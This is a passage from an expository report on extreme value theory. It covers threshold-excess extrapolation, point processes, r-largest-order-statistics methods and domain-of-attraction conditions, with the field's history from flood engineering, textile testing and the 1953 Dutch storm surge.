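The mean excess is linear in v, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). It rises if ξ is between 0 and 1, is flat if ξ = 0 and falls if ξ is negative. *When does the mean excess plot look linear?* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2010) discusses the corresponding plot, in which an analyst computes the average excess in the sample at many thresholds and checks whether the points settle on a line. The line identifies the model because a linear mean-excess function characterizes the GPD.

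Smith and Weissman's book lists the ten largest of 393 insurance claims that an oil company made over 15 years. The average claim was 7.6 in the book's units. Nine claims exceeded 40, by 138 on average, and four exceeded 100, by 229 on average. An average excess that rises with the threshold suggests a positive ξ. But the largest claim was 776, and without it the average excess over 40 would be 63 instead of 138. At high thresholds, where the theorem's approximation is best, one or two observations can determine the plot's shape.

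If ξ is 1 or more, the mean excess is infinite, because the survival function of the GPD falls off like y^(−1/ξ), which is too slow for the area under it to be finite. The variance is already infinite from ξ = 1/2 upwards. The average excess in a finite sample is always finite, so an analyst can draw the mean excess plot even when the quantity it estimates is infinite. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes a substitute for the mean excess that exists for every distribution. The same paper cites Cirillo and Taleb, who concluded in 2020 that the sizes of pandemics have an infinite mean once they are transformed to a scale without an upper bound.

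For ξ = 0 and an infinite endpoint, de Haan's 1971 report shows that the excesses approach an exponential distribution if and only if the mean squared excess, divided by the square of the mean excess e(u), approaches 2. In that case, e(u) can serve as the scale σ(u).

### The extrapolation formula

Let ζ = S(u) be the fraction of values above the threshold. The link between S and the excesses from the start of the report, S(x) = S(u) × P(X − u > x − u, given X > u), now has an explicit second factor:

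S(x) ≈ ζ·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) for x above u.

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1/n, the value of S at the tail quantile Q(n), and multiplying by n gives

nζ·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = 1, so 1 + ξ(x − u)/σ = (nζ)^ξ.

Solving for x,

Q(n) ≈ u + σ·[(nζ)^ξ − 1]/ξ,

and for ξ = 0,

Q(n) ≈ u + σ·ln(nζ).

Here nζ is the expected number of values above u among n, and the formula applies when nζ is at least 1. When nζ = 1, the formula gives u. Bücher and Zhou give the same expression with a small probability p in place of 1/n. In practice one replaces ζ by k/m, where k of the m observations exceed u, as in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026).

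Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 scores exceed u = 4 and that a fit to the 50 excesses gives σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.1. The staff want to estimate the level that one score in 10,000 exceeds, but their sample has only a tenth that many scores.

1. The fraction above the threshold is ζ = 50/1,000 = 0.05, so nζ = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500.
2. Raising this to the power ξ gives 500^0.1 = 1.862.
3. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1 gives 8.62.
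4. Multiplying by σ gives 6.89, and adding u gives Q(10,000) ≈ 10.9.

If the GPD fits exactly above 4, starting from any higher threshold gives the same answer. At v = 6 the scale is 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0, and the fraction of scores above 6 is 0.05 × 1.25^(−10) = 0.00537. The formula then gives 6 + 1.0 × (53.7^0.1 − 1)/0.1, which is 10.9 again. With real data the two answers would differ, and a large difference would be a warning that the GPD may not fit well above 4.

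The result depends much more on ξ. The next table keeps u, ζ and σ as they are and changes only the shape.

| Shape ξ | Q(1,000) | Q(10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 10.9 |

Fifty excesses are too few to determine which row is right. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from k excesses is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, which here is 0.16, larger than the step from one row to the next. Extrapolations from real fits would differ a little less than the rows do, because samples that give a higher ξ tend to give a lower σ. Extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, from a thousand queries to a billion, would make the differences between the rows far larger.

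Confidence intervals from real data are wide even for short extrapolations. In the analysis of the Maiquetía rainfall, the estimated median of the largest daily total in 50 years is 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 to 247 mm. The record itself is only slightly shorter than 50 years.

### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, the gap between the true excess distribution and the best GPD shrinks to zero as u approaches the upper endpoint. The theorem does not give the threshold needed for a particular accuracy, or a bound on the error at the u an analyst has chosen. Further assumptions about F are needed to derive a rate of convergence. Raoult and Worms derived one in 2003, according to *Strong Convergence of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2023).

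Even a small gap can matter for extrapolation, because the gap in the theorem is a difference between probabilities, while extrapolation depends on ratios of very small probabilities. In the worked example, Q(10,000) is the point that an excess passes with probability 1/500, or 0.002, so an error of 0.001 would mean the true probability was half or one and a half times that.

An artificial distribution shows how badly a GPD fitted at too low a threshold can extrapolate. Suppose 5% of scores exceed 4. With probability 0.999 the excess over 4 is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 1 plus an exponential amount with mean 10. Above a threshold of 5 the excesses are exactly exponential, so the theorem holds with ξ = 0. But at a threshold of 4, the GPD with ξ = −1 and σ = 1 differs from the true distribution function of the excesses by at most 0.001. An analyst with 50 excesses has a 95%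 chance of seeing only excesses from the uniform part, and would reasonably conclude that no score can go much above 5. Yet one score in 20,000 exceeds 5, and one in 200,000 exceeds 28.

The theorem justifies extrapolating by a fixed factor from a rising threshold. If nζ stays at 500, say, while u moves towards the endpoint, the error in the formula for Q(n) becomes negligible compared with σ(u). But the company's 1,000 scores limit how high u can be, while nζ grows with the number of future queries, and the theorem does not bound the error in that case.

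Even for distributions smoother than the artificial one, the ξ that fits best at a finite threshold generally differs from the limiting ξ, as with short blocks, and changes as u rises. Threshold stability therefore holds only approximately at any level the data can reach. Extrapolations far beyond the data treat it as exact, so they will "inevitably be biased", as Belzile and Davison write in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*.

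## How do block maxima, threshold excesses and the few largest values fit together?

The GEV distribution and the GPD share the shape ξ because they describe the same points, the highest values of a large sample. These points approximately form a Poisson process, and the distributions of the maximum, of the excesses over a threshold and of the ten largest values all follow from it.

### Counting the scores above a level

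Each of n iid scores exceeds a level x with probability S(x), so the number of scores above x has a binomial distribution with mean n·S(x). When n is large and S(x) is small, the binomial distribution is close to the Poisson distribution with the same mean. If that mean is λ, the Poisson probability of exactly k scores above x is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. For 1,000 scores and S(x) = 0.002, λ is 2 and the Poisson probability of no score above x is 0.1353, compared with the exact binomial value of 0.1351.

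A Poisson process extends the model from the number of points to their positions. It scatters points over a region so that no two coincide, the number in any part A has a Poisson distribution with some mean Λ(A), and the numbers in non-overlapping parts are independent. Calls to an emergency line during a day are a good example. An hour at noon may have a higher mean than an hour at midnight, but the number of calls in one hour does not affect the number in another.

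The error bound S(u) that Feidt proved for the maximum also holds for all the scores above a threshold u taken together. For any event that concerns only those scores, such as "three scores exceed u and one of them exceeds 2u", the true probability differs by at most S(u) from the probability under a Poisson process whose mean count above each x is n·S(x). The shape parameter ξ enters only when a formula replaces the unknown n·S(x).

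### The point-process theorem

Plot the i-th of n scores at the horizontal position i/(n + 1), which stands for time, and at the height (Xᵢ − bₙ)/aₙ. Suppose that the normalized maxima of F converge to a GEV distribution with parameters μ, σ and ξ. Then, as n grows, the points above any level x that lies above the lower end of that GEV distribution converge to a Poisson process. Its expected number of points above x is

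Λ(x) = [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−(x−μ)/σ) if ξ = 0. If ξ is negative, Λ(x) is zero beyond the upper endpoint. A fraction t of the time axis has t·Λ(x) expected points, because iid scores are equally likely to be high at any time. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, take this theorem as the starting point for the whole theory of single-variable extremes.

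The derivation of the GPD already used the fact that n·S(aₙx + bₙ) approaches this same expression. The number of scores above x is binomial, and its mean converges while the probability for each score shrinks to zero, so its limit is a Poisson distribution. Counts in two separate bands are slightly dependent, since a score in one band cannot also be in the other, but the dependence vanishes when only a few of a great many scores are high enough to fall in either band.

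The theorem covers only high levels because the other points pile up near a single value. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1 and the constants bₙ = 0 and aₙ = n, the median score of 2 has the height 2/n. Half of all the points therefore lie between 1/n and 2/n, and they crowd towards zero as n grows. The expected number of points above a height of 1 is n·S(n), which equals 1 for every sample size. *A Poisson process reparameterisation for Bayesian inference for extremes* (Sharkey and Tawn, 2016) describes the same behaviour in the general case, where normalizing sends all the small points to one value and keeps the large ones apart.

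### Maxima and excesses from the same process

The maximum is at most x exactly when no point lies above x. The Poisson probability of no points is e^(−Λ(x)), so

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

which is the GEV formula. For the GPD, take a single point that lies above u. It lies above a higher level x with probability

Λ(x)/Λ(u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ), where σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ).

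The GPD scale therefore equals the GEV scale when the threshold is μ, the level that one point exceeds on average.

In the earlier river example, the highest level in a year has μ = 4 metres, σ = 0.5 metres and ξ = 0.2. If separate floods are independent, the expected number of floods above 5 metres is 1.4^(−5) = 0.186 a year. A year without such a flood has probability e^(−0.186) = 0.83, which matches the GEV formula, and a year with two or more has probability 0.015. Excesses over 5 metres have scale 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, so a flood that passes 5 metres also passes 6 metres with probability 0.28.

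A threshold fit also gives the distribution of the maximum. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 scores exceeded 4, and the fitted GPD had σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.1. Twenty scores contain one above 4 on average, so their maximum has location μ = 4 and scale σ = 0.8. Ten thousand scores make up 500 such blocks. By the rule for longer blocks, their maximum has location 4 + 0.8 × (500^0.1 − 1)/0.1 = 10.9 and scale 0.8 × 500^0.1 = 1.49. This location equals the Q(10,000) from the threshold formula.

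Analysts can also fit μ, σ and ξ directly to all the values above u using the probability density of the Poisson process. Unlike the GPD scale, these parameters do not depend on the threshold, so the approach is convenient when the extremes change with time or another variable. But they are harder to compute. Belzile and colleagues report that the routines in common packages often fail to converge, mostly because of poor starting values and several local maxima. Part of the difficulty is that μ and σ for a long block describe a level far above most of the data, so a small change in ξ changes both. Sharkey and Tawn avoid this by dividing the data into roughly as many blocks as there are values above the threshold, which puts μ close to the threshold, then converting the results to yearly maxima. On simulated data with 300 values above the threshold, 5,000 steps of their sampling algorithm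 gave smoother estimates than five million steps without the conversion.

### The r largest values

Let x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xᵣ be the r largest values in a block. In the Poisson process, points at exactly these heights and no others above xᵣ have the joint density

λ(x₁) × … × λ(xᵣ) × exp(−Λ(xᵣ)), with λ(x) = (1/σ)·[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ−1).

The formula can be derived by placing a very short interval of length δ around each height. The probability of a point in the interval around xᵢ is about λ(xᵢ)·δ, and the probability of no point elsewhere above xᵣ is about exp(−Λ(xᵣ)). Since these regions do not overlap, the probabilities multiply. With r = 1, the formula is the density of the GEV distribution.

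Ishay Weissman proposed this density as a statistical model in 1978. According to Smith and Weissman, Richard Smith applied it in 1986 to the ten highest sea levels of each year in Venice between 1931 and 1981. Jonathan Tawn extended the method from ξ = 0 to other values of ξ in 1988. The density has the same μ, σ and ξ as the GEV distribution, so a fit to the ten highest levels of each year also describes the yearly maximum. *evgmrf* (2026), a software package for extreme value models, still offers the method alongside the GEV distribution and the GPD.

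The method suits data that come as lists of the top few, such as sports results. Smith and Weissman give the ten best women's 3,000-metre times of each year from 1974 to 1993. They include only one time per athlete because the density assumes independent values.

In the table of twelve scores at the start of the report, keeping the two largest in each block instead of only the largest recovers 4.6, which the block-maxima method dropped. It also adds 3.0, which is barely above the median of the twelve.

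### How many values to keep

A larger r gives more data to fit but makes the limit approximation worse. The r-th largest of B values lies near Q(B/r), so as r increases the limit formula has to hold at lower levels. For tails close to a power law, *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* works out both effects. The variance of the estimated ξ is about ξ²/r, so using four times as many values halves the standard error. The bias grows as the lowest value included moves down into the bulk of the data.

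Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach*, choose r by testing, for each r, whether the r largest values of every block fit the joint density. They correct for the number of tests and keep the largest r that passes.

They applied the procedure to sea levels at Lowestoft, in eastern England, from 1964 to 2014. The gauge recorded levels hourly until 1992 and every fifteen minutes after that. One storm can produce many high readings, so they took the highest reading of each year, removed the readings around it, took the highest one left, and so on. They tested keeping up to r = 125 values per year and settled on 33. With yearly maxima alone, the 95% confidence interval for the 100-year level ran from 4.33 to 6.39 metres. With r = 33 it ran from 4.21 to 4.64 metres, about a fifth as wide, because the upper end was much lower.

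For a rain gauge in Atlantic City with 141 years of daily records, the same researchers chose r = 8, and the standard error of ξ fell from 0.071 to 0.032. One of their two tests rejected no r up to 10, while the other rejected 9 and 10. A year has only 365 daily totals, compared with at least 8,760 readings at Lowestoft, so the tenth largest daily total is much less extreme.

The narrower intervals reflect only sampling error, so they will be in the wrong place if the 33rd highest level of a year is not extreme enough for the limit to apply. The tests only partly protect against this. Bader and colleagues simulated 100 blocks in which the four largest values followed the model and the next two did not. Without the correction for multiple tests, the best of their tests chose r = 4 in 80% of the runs, and the other two did so in 68% and 60%.

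### A closed formula for exponential tails

When ξ = 0, one can work out the best-fitting parameters by hand. Treat a sample of m scores as a single block. The logarithm of the joint density of its r largest values is

−r·ln σ − Σ(xᵢ − μ)/σ − e^(−(xᵣ−μ)/σ),

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, r. Maximum likelihood chooses the μ and σ that make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives e^(−(xᵣ−μ)/σ) = r, which means that the model expects r points above xᵣ. Hence μ = xᵣ + σ ln r. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero and using this result gives

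σ = (x₁ + … + xᵣ)/r − xᵣ,

the mean of the r largest scores minus the r-th largest. Since n scores make up n/m blocks, the location for n scores is μ + σ ln(n/m), and therefore

Q(n) ≈ xᵣ + σ ln(rn/m).

This is the threshold formula for ξ = 0, with the r-th largest score as the threshold and r/m as the fraction of scores above it.

Suppose that the ten largest of the company's 1,000 scores are

7.5, 6.3, 6.0, 5.5, 5.4, 5.1, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6.

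These numbers are invented. Their mean is 5.48, so σ = 5.48 − 4.6 = 0.88. For a million queries, rn/m is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.21, so Q(1,000,000) ≈ 4.6 + 0.88 × 9.21 = 12.7. For a billion queries, the logarithm is 16.1 and the forecast is 18.8.

If the tail is a power law, the logarithms of the scores have an exponential tail, so the same estimator applies to them. The mean of ln xᵢ − ln xᵣ then estimates ξ. This is Hill's estimator, which Bruce Hill derived in 1975 for a tail that is exactly a power law above a known threshold. The forecast becomes xᵣ·(rn/m)^ξ. The ten scores give ξ = 0.164 and Q(1,000,000) ≈ 20.8, against 12.7 for the exponential tail. Ten scores are far too few to determine which tail is right.

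### The gaps between the largest scores

The closed formula also has a simple error analysis, which depends on the memoryless property of the exponential distribution. Suppose ten light bulbs with exponential lifetimes averaging 1,000 hours start burning together. The first failure comes after 1,000/10 = 100 hours on average. The nine survivors are then as good as new, so the next failure comes 1,000/9, or about 111, hours later on average, however long the first one took. The last bulb burns alone for another 1,000 hours on average.

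Scores with an exponential tail behave in the same way, with excesses over a threshold in place of lifetimes. The gap Dᵢ between the i-th and the (i + 1)-th largest score is exponential with mean σ/i, and the gaps are independent of each other, so the values i·Dᵢ are independent exponential variables with mean σ. Weissman showed in 1978 that this holds approximately for the top scores of a large sample from any distribution in the Gumbel domain of attraction. Tawn later suggested testing the fit by checking whether the values of i·Dᵢ look exponential. Bader and colleagues point out that this test requires knowing the domain of attraction, because data with a Fréchet or Weibull limit must be transformed first.

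In the example, the nine gaps are 1.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them by 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 1.2, 0.6, 1.5, 0.4, 1.5, 1.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These add up to 8.8, and a tenth of that is 0.88, the estimate of σ. The two always agree exactly, because the distances of the r largest scores from xᵣ are sums of gaps, and Dᵢ appears in i of them. The estimate is therefore a tenth of the sum of nine independent exponential variables, each with mean σ, so its standard error is about a third of its value and it is 10% too low on average.

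A 95% confidence interval for σ is 0.56 to 2.14. With 4.6 held fixed, the forecast for a billion queries ranges from 13.6 to 39.1 across this interval, even assuming that ξ is exactly zero.

Most of the noise in the top score comes from the gap between it and the second-highest, which has mean σ and standard deviation σ. This gap exceeds 3σ in about one sample in twenty, so a top score far ahead of the second is weak evidence of anything unusual. Adding the variances of all the gaps below the top score gives it a standard deviation of 1.28σ, compared with 0.32σ for the tenth largest. As in the earlier table of maxima, a larger sample does not reduce this spread.

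Jones and colleagues draw a least-squares line through the ten highest scores, whereas the maximum-likelihood formula gives the top score only a tenth of the weight in the mean. Even with that formula, raising the top score from 7.5 to 8.5 would increase σ from 0.88 to 0.98 and the forecast for a billion queries from 18.8 to 20.4.

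## How did the theory grow out of flood records and strength tests?

By 1914, before either limit theorem existed, American engineers were drawing a line through the largest observations in river records and extending it. Over the next sixty years, textile researchers, mathematicians and hydrologists each worked out part of the theory, often without knowing of the others' results.

### Flood records and the return period

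An engineer who builds a dam has to decide how large a flood it must let through. Early formulas usually gave a single design flood, calculated from the area that the river drains, and did not say how often a larger one would come. In 1914 the American engineer Weston Fuller connected size with frequency. If A is the average of a river's yearly maxima, he estimated the largest flood in T years as

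A × (1 + 0.8 log₁₀ T).

This gives 2.6 times A for 100 years and 3.4 times A for 1,000 years. Each tenfold increase in T adds the same amount, so in modern terms Fuller assumed a tail with ξ = 0. He chose this form to summarize the records he had collected, not for any theoretical reason.

*Hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea of the return period to Fuller. Emil Gumbel did much to popularize it. The return period of a level is the average number of years between exceedances. If the yearly maximum exceeds the level with probability P, independently from year to year, the first exceedance comes in year t with probability (1 − P)^(t−1)·P, and the average of t is 1/P. A 100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, no matter how recent the last one was.

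The chance of at least one T-year flood in l years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^l. For the 100-year flood this is 26% over 30 years and 63% over 100 years. An engineer who accepts only a 5% chance of failure in a century must design for a return period of about 1,950 years. Volpi and colleagues prove that even if wet years come in runs, the average gap between exceedances is still 1/P, where P is the chance of exceedance in any one year. But the gaps are then a mix of many short ones and a few long ones, and the formula for the chance of failure no longer holds.

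Engineers compared a formula with a river's record by plotting each yearly maximum against an estimated return period. Allen Hazen, a contemporary of Fuller, gave the i-th largest of m maxima a return period of 2m/(2i − 1) years. Another common rule gives it (m + 1)/i. The largest flood in a 50-year record is a 100-year flood by Hazen's rule and a 51-year flood by the second. Engineers had to extend the curve beyond the record by eye.

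### The weakest point of a thread

Leonard Tippett, a statistician with the British cotton industry's research association, began with the range of a sample, its largest value minus its smallest. In 1925 he published a table of the average range for samples of 2 to 1,000 values from a normal distribution. The average range is 3.08 standard deviations for ten values and 6.48 for 1,000, so a factory tester could now estimate a standard deviation by dividing the range of ten readings by 3.08. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz had already written about the range of normal samples in 1922, and Edward Dodd had considered the largest value for other distributions in 1923.

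These calculations required a known distribution F, and nobody knew F for the strength of cotton yarn. A long thread is only as strong as the weakest of the short pieces that make it up. If a 10 cm piece holds a given load with probability 0.99, and the pieces are independent, a 10 m thread holds it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Tippett's colleague Frederick Peirce set out this weakest-link argument in 1926. Laboratories tested short pieces, but looms pulled on long threads, so the mills needed the far lower tail of the strength distribution, which the tests seldom reached. According to UCAR's *Statistics of Weather and Climate Extremes*, Tippett applied the limit distributions he derived with Ronald Fisher to this problem.

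### Limit laws that do not require F

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published the first of the limit laws in 1927, though some accounts date the paper to 1926 or 1937. Paul Lévy and others were studying the limits of sums at the time. Gomes (2024), in *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)*, explains that Fréchet adapted Lévy's stability equation by noticing that the maximum of several maxima is still a maximum. This block argument leads to max-stability.

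Gomes credits Fréchet with finding only the Fréchet distribution, while Bingham (2007), in *Regular variation and probability*, also credits him with the Weibull type. Neither credits him with the Gumbel type, the only one of the three that needs a shift to be max-stable. A search that allowed only changes of scale would therefore miss it.

Fisher and Tippett published all three types of limit distribution in 1928. They described a single family with one shape parameter h, with the Gumbel type as its limit when h tends to zero, although many people credit later writers with joining the types. They gave no references and only sketched their proofs, according to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022). They warned that maxima of normal data approach the Gumbel limit extremely slowly, and worked out a closer approximation for finite samples. With their results, a researcher could describe the strength of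 long threads using a formula with a few unknown constants, without first finding the distribution for short threads.

Even people who had a formula for F had no simple way to tell which limit applied until 1936, when Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician then in exile in Istanbul, gave conditions based on the hazard rate f(x)/S(x). This rate is the probability, per unit of x, that a value that reaches x lies just above it. For a distribution with a density, a few lines of calculus are often enough to check the conditions. They are sufficient but not necessary, so a distribution that fails them may still have a limit. Von Mises also combined the three types into the single formula with a shape parameter that statisticians use today.

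Boris Gnedenko gave the first rigorous treatment of the whole theorem in 1943. The paper was one of several on maxima that he published from 1940 onwards, according to *A conversation with B. V. Gnedenko*. He proved that there is no fourth type and found exact conditions for convergence to the Fréchet and Weibull limits. The Gumbel case took much longer. Bingham credits D. G. Mejzler with progress in 1949 and Michael Marcus and Mark Pinsky with completing the work in 1969. De Haan gave his own solution in 1970 and 1971.

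Gnedenko's proofs were longer than they needed to be because he did not use the theory of regular variation, which Jovan Karamata had published in 1930. The theory deals with functions that behave roughly like powers when their argument is large, and the tail of a distribution with a Fréchet limit is such a function. Karamata and his pupils did not make the connection either, and they had turned to other work by 1963. When Bingham asked one of the group, Ranko Bojanic, why they had given up, he replied that they "hadn't known what it was good for".

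### Three engineers' problems and one formula

Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, did not discover the limit law that now carries his name. He wanted to explain why large test pieces break at lower stresses than small pieces of the same material. In 1939 he modelled the probability of fracture at stress x as

1 − exp(−V·(x/x₀)^m),

where V is the volume of the piece, and x₀ and m are constants of the material. Doubling V has the same effect as requiring two pieces to survive instead of one, which is the weakest-link argument again. The stress that breaks a given share of pieces is proportional to V^(−1/m). If m = 10, a piece with eight times the volume breaks at 81% of the stress. Engineers could therefore use tests on small specimens to predict the strength of large parts.

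Gumbel, a German statistician, brought the limit theory to flood engineers. He actively opposed the Nazis, lost his post at Heidelberg shortly before they came to power, and found refuge in Paris. From 1937 he worked on forecasting floods, first in France and after 1940 in the United States. According to a biography from San Diego State University, he combined results by several authors who were apparently unaware of each other's work.

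If yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, they fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against −ln(−ln q), where q is the probability of a lower yearly maximum. An engineer could extend this line to estimate the 1,000-year flood and justify its shape with a theorem. Gumbel insisted that the climate and the river basin must stay the same, both during the record and in the years the forecast covers. "It is only under these obvious conditions that forecasts can be made", he wrote in 1941. His *Statistics of Extremes* (1958) was the first book devoted entirely to the subject, and Gnedenko directed the Russian edition.

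Drawing a straight line on Gumbel's scale means assuming that ξ = 0. In 1955 the British meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson removed this restriction by working out how to apply von Mises's general formula to records of yearly maxima. Some statisticians therefore call the distribution von Mises–Jenkinson. Jenkinson's shape parameter had the opposite sign to ξ, and hydrologists have often kept his convention.

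We can estimate ξ from a record of maxima because, by the rule for longer blocks, the spread of two-year maxima is 2^ξ times the spread of yearly maxima. A ratio of 1.15 corresponds to ξ = 0.2 and a ratio of 0.87 to ξ = −0.2. Both ratios are so close to 1 that they are hard to distinguish with only a few decades of data.

### How high should a Dutch dike be?

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge in the North Sea broke through the Dutch dikes. Bingham puts the deaths at 1,783 in the Netherlands and 307 in Britain. The Dutch government appointed the Delta Committee to plan new defences. For the densely populated west, the committee chose a level that the sea would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. The records went back only about a century, so there was about a 1% chance that they contained even one surge that high.

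The Dutch therefore had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100. Suppose the 100-year sea level is 0.7 m above the ten-year level. Each further tenfold step in the return period raises the level by about 10^ξ times the previous rise, and the 10,000-year level is two steps beyond the 100-year level.

| Shape ξ | Rise from the 100-year to the 10,000-year level |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.0 m |
| 0 | 1.4 m |
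| 0.1 | 2.0 m |

David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the committee, also asked what the right probability was. In 1956 he treated the height of a dike as an economic decision. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected damage from future floods, and the best height minimizes the sum of building cost and expected damage. His calculation requires the probability of a surge above every height the builders might choose, so it also depends on the tail, which he assumed was exponential.

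Bingham regards de Haan's 1970 doctoral thesis as one result of the priority the Netherlands gave to extreme values after the flood. De Haan was the first to apply regular variation systematically to limit theorems in probability, and his thesis gave mathematicians a common method for the Fréchet, Weibull and Gumbel cases.

### Using every large flood

Because yearly maxima leave out the second flood of a wet year, many hydrologists preferred to use every flood above a chosen level. Bingham and Ostaszewski date threshold methods to the 1970s, but hydrologists were using such records, which they called partial-duration series, by the 1940s. In 1949 Walter Langbein worked out how the return periods from the two kinds of record are related. If floods above a level come independently and on average once in T years, a year contains at least one with probability 1 − e^(−1/T). The return period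 based on yearly maxima is therefore

1/(1 − e^(−1/T)).

This is 1.58 years for T = 1, 10.5 for T = 10 and 100.5 for T = 100, so the choice of record hardly affects the return period of a rare flood.

In 1970 Petar Todorovic and Emir Zelenhasić modeled the number of floods with a Poisson distribution and the amounts by which they exceeded a threshold with an exponential distribution. Together, these assumptions imply a Gumbel distribution for the yearly maximum. The exponential distribution was convenient and often fitted well, but no general theorem supported it.

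Balkema and de Haan, in 1974, and Pickands, in 1975, provided the theorem, which supports the exponential distribution only when ξ = 0. Pickands also gave a simple way to estimate ξ. Let x_k be the k-th largest value in the sample. The step from x_2k to x_k halves the share of the sample at or above the level, and so does the step from x_4k to x_2k, so the ratio of the two gaps is about 2^ξ:

ξ ≈ log₂[(x_k − x_2k)/(x_2k − x_4k)].

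For the ten invented risk scores used earlier, the ratio at k = 2 is (6.3 − 5.5)/(5.5 − 4.8) = 1.14, which gives ξ ≈ 0.19. At k = 1 the ratio is 1.5 and ξ ≈ 0.58, so the estimate is very unstable in a sample this small.

### Fitting the generalized Pareto distribution

In the 1980s statisticians turned the theorem into a practical method. Many of them met for two weeks in the summer of 1983 at Vimeiro, Portugal, and researchers later nicknamed the meeting the zeroth of the field's regular conferences. According to Gomes, the speakers included Pickands, de Haan and Weissman, and Anthony Davison and Richard Smith contributed papers.

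The standard theory of maximum likelihood assumes that the range of possible values is fixed, but the upper endpoint of a GPD with negative ξ changes with the parameters. In 1985 Smith showed that the usual approximations for the error of the estimates still hold if ξ is above −1/2, which let analysts attach a standard error to a fitted tail, but fail below that value. In 1987 Jonathan Hosking and James Wallis compared estimators on simulated data and found that simpler methods based on averages were more reliable than maximum likelihood in samples of fewer than 500 excesses.

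Davison and Smith brought this work together in *Models for exceedances over high thresholds* (1990). They let the parameters of the GPD depend on other variables, modelled when exceedances occur, and accounted for seasons and clustered extremes. They also developed ways to check the fit and measure how strongly the few largest observations influence it. Their examples included river flows and wave heights. An engineer with a wave record could now use one model in which winter storms are both more frequent and larger than summer ones, a distinction that annual maxima cannot show.

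## Which distributions lead to which limit?

An analyst with only data must estimate ξ, as Davison and Smith did, but one who knows the distribution's formula can calculate ξ from the behaviour of the survival function S near the upper endpoint.

### Gnedenko's conditions

Gnedenko showed in 1943 that a distribution belongs to the Fréchet domain with index α exactly when, for every positive x,

S(tx)/S(t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞.

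Such an S is called regularly varying with index −α. Multiplying a high level by a fixed factor divides the chance of exceeding it by a number that barely depends on the level. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1, doubling the level halves the chance exactly. For the Cauchy distribution, doubling the level roughly halves the chance, from S(10) = 0.03173 to S(20) = 0.01590, a ratio of 0.501. For the normal distribution, the ratio S(2t)/S(t) tends to zero as t grows. It is 0.0014 at t = 2 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at t = 4.

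A regularly varying S may also be a power of x multiplied by a factor that changes more and more slowly, such as ln x, which grows by only 5% when x doubles from one million. The exponential of a gamma variable has a log-gamma distribution, whose tail has this form, and *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (2015) lists this distribution in the Fréchet domain.

To be in the Weibull domain, F must have a finite upper endpoint x*, and 1/(x* − X) must satisfy the Fréchet condition with index α. Halving a threshold's distance to x* then divides the probability of exceeding the threshold by about 2^α. For example, if X is uniform on 0 to 1, 1/(1 − X) has a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

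The condition for the Gumbel domain involves an extra function. There must be a positive a(t), the auxiliary function, for which

S(t + x·a(t))/S(t) → e^(−x) as t → x*.

Near the level t, each further step of length a(t) divides the exceedance probability S by about e. For the normal distribution, one can take a(t) = 1/t. The ratio S(t + 1/t)/S(t) is then 0.34 at t = 4 and 0.36 at t = 10, close to its limit of 1/e, or about 0.37.

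Replacing e^(−x) by (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) in the Gumbel condition gives a single condition for all three domains, which is the limit theorem for threshold excesses. The conditions can also be stated through the tail quantile Q, as *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) does for two of the domains. F is in the Fréchet domain if and only if Q(cn)/Q(n) approaches c^ξ for every positive c. For the Weibull domain, the same condition applies to x* − Q(n), with a negative ξ.

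### The von Mises test

Checking these limits directly can be awkward, and von Mises's conditions are usually easier. For a distribution with a density f, let

r(x) = S(x)/f(x),

the reciprocal of the hazard rate. If the derivative r′(x) approaches a number ξ as x approaches the upper endpoint, F is in the domain of attraction with that ξ.

To see why, note that the derivative of ln S is −f/S, or −1/r. Integrating from t to t + y gives

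S(t + y)/S(t) = exp(−∫ du/r(t + u)), with u running from 0 to y.

If r′ is close to ξ everywhere above t, then r(t + u) is close to r(t) + ξu. The integral is then close to (1/ξ)·ln(1 + ξy/r(t)), and

S(t + y)/S(t) ≈ [1 + ξy/r(t)]^(−1/ξ).

This is the survival function of a GPD with shape ξ and scale r(t). By Pickands's theorem, the maxima then have a GEV limit with the same ξ.

The test takes one line for the three distributions worked by hand earlier.

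- For the exponential distribution with mean 1, r(x) = 1, so r′ = 0.
- For the Pareto distribution, r(x) = x/α, so r′ = 1/α.
- For the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, r(x) = 1 − x, so r′ = −1.

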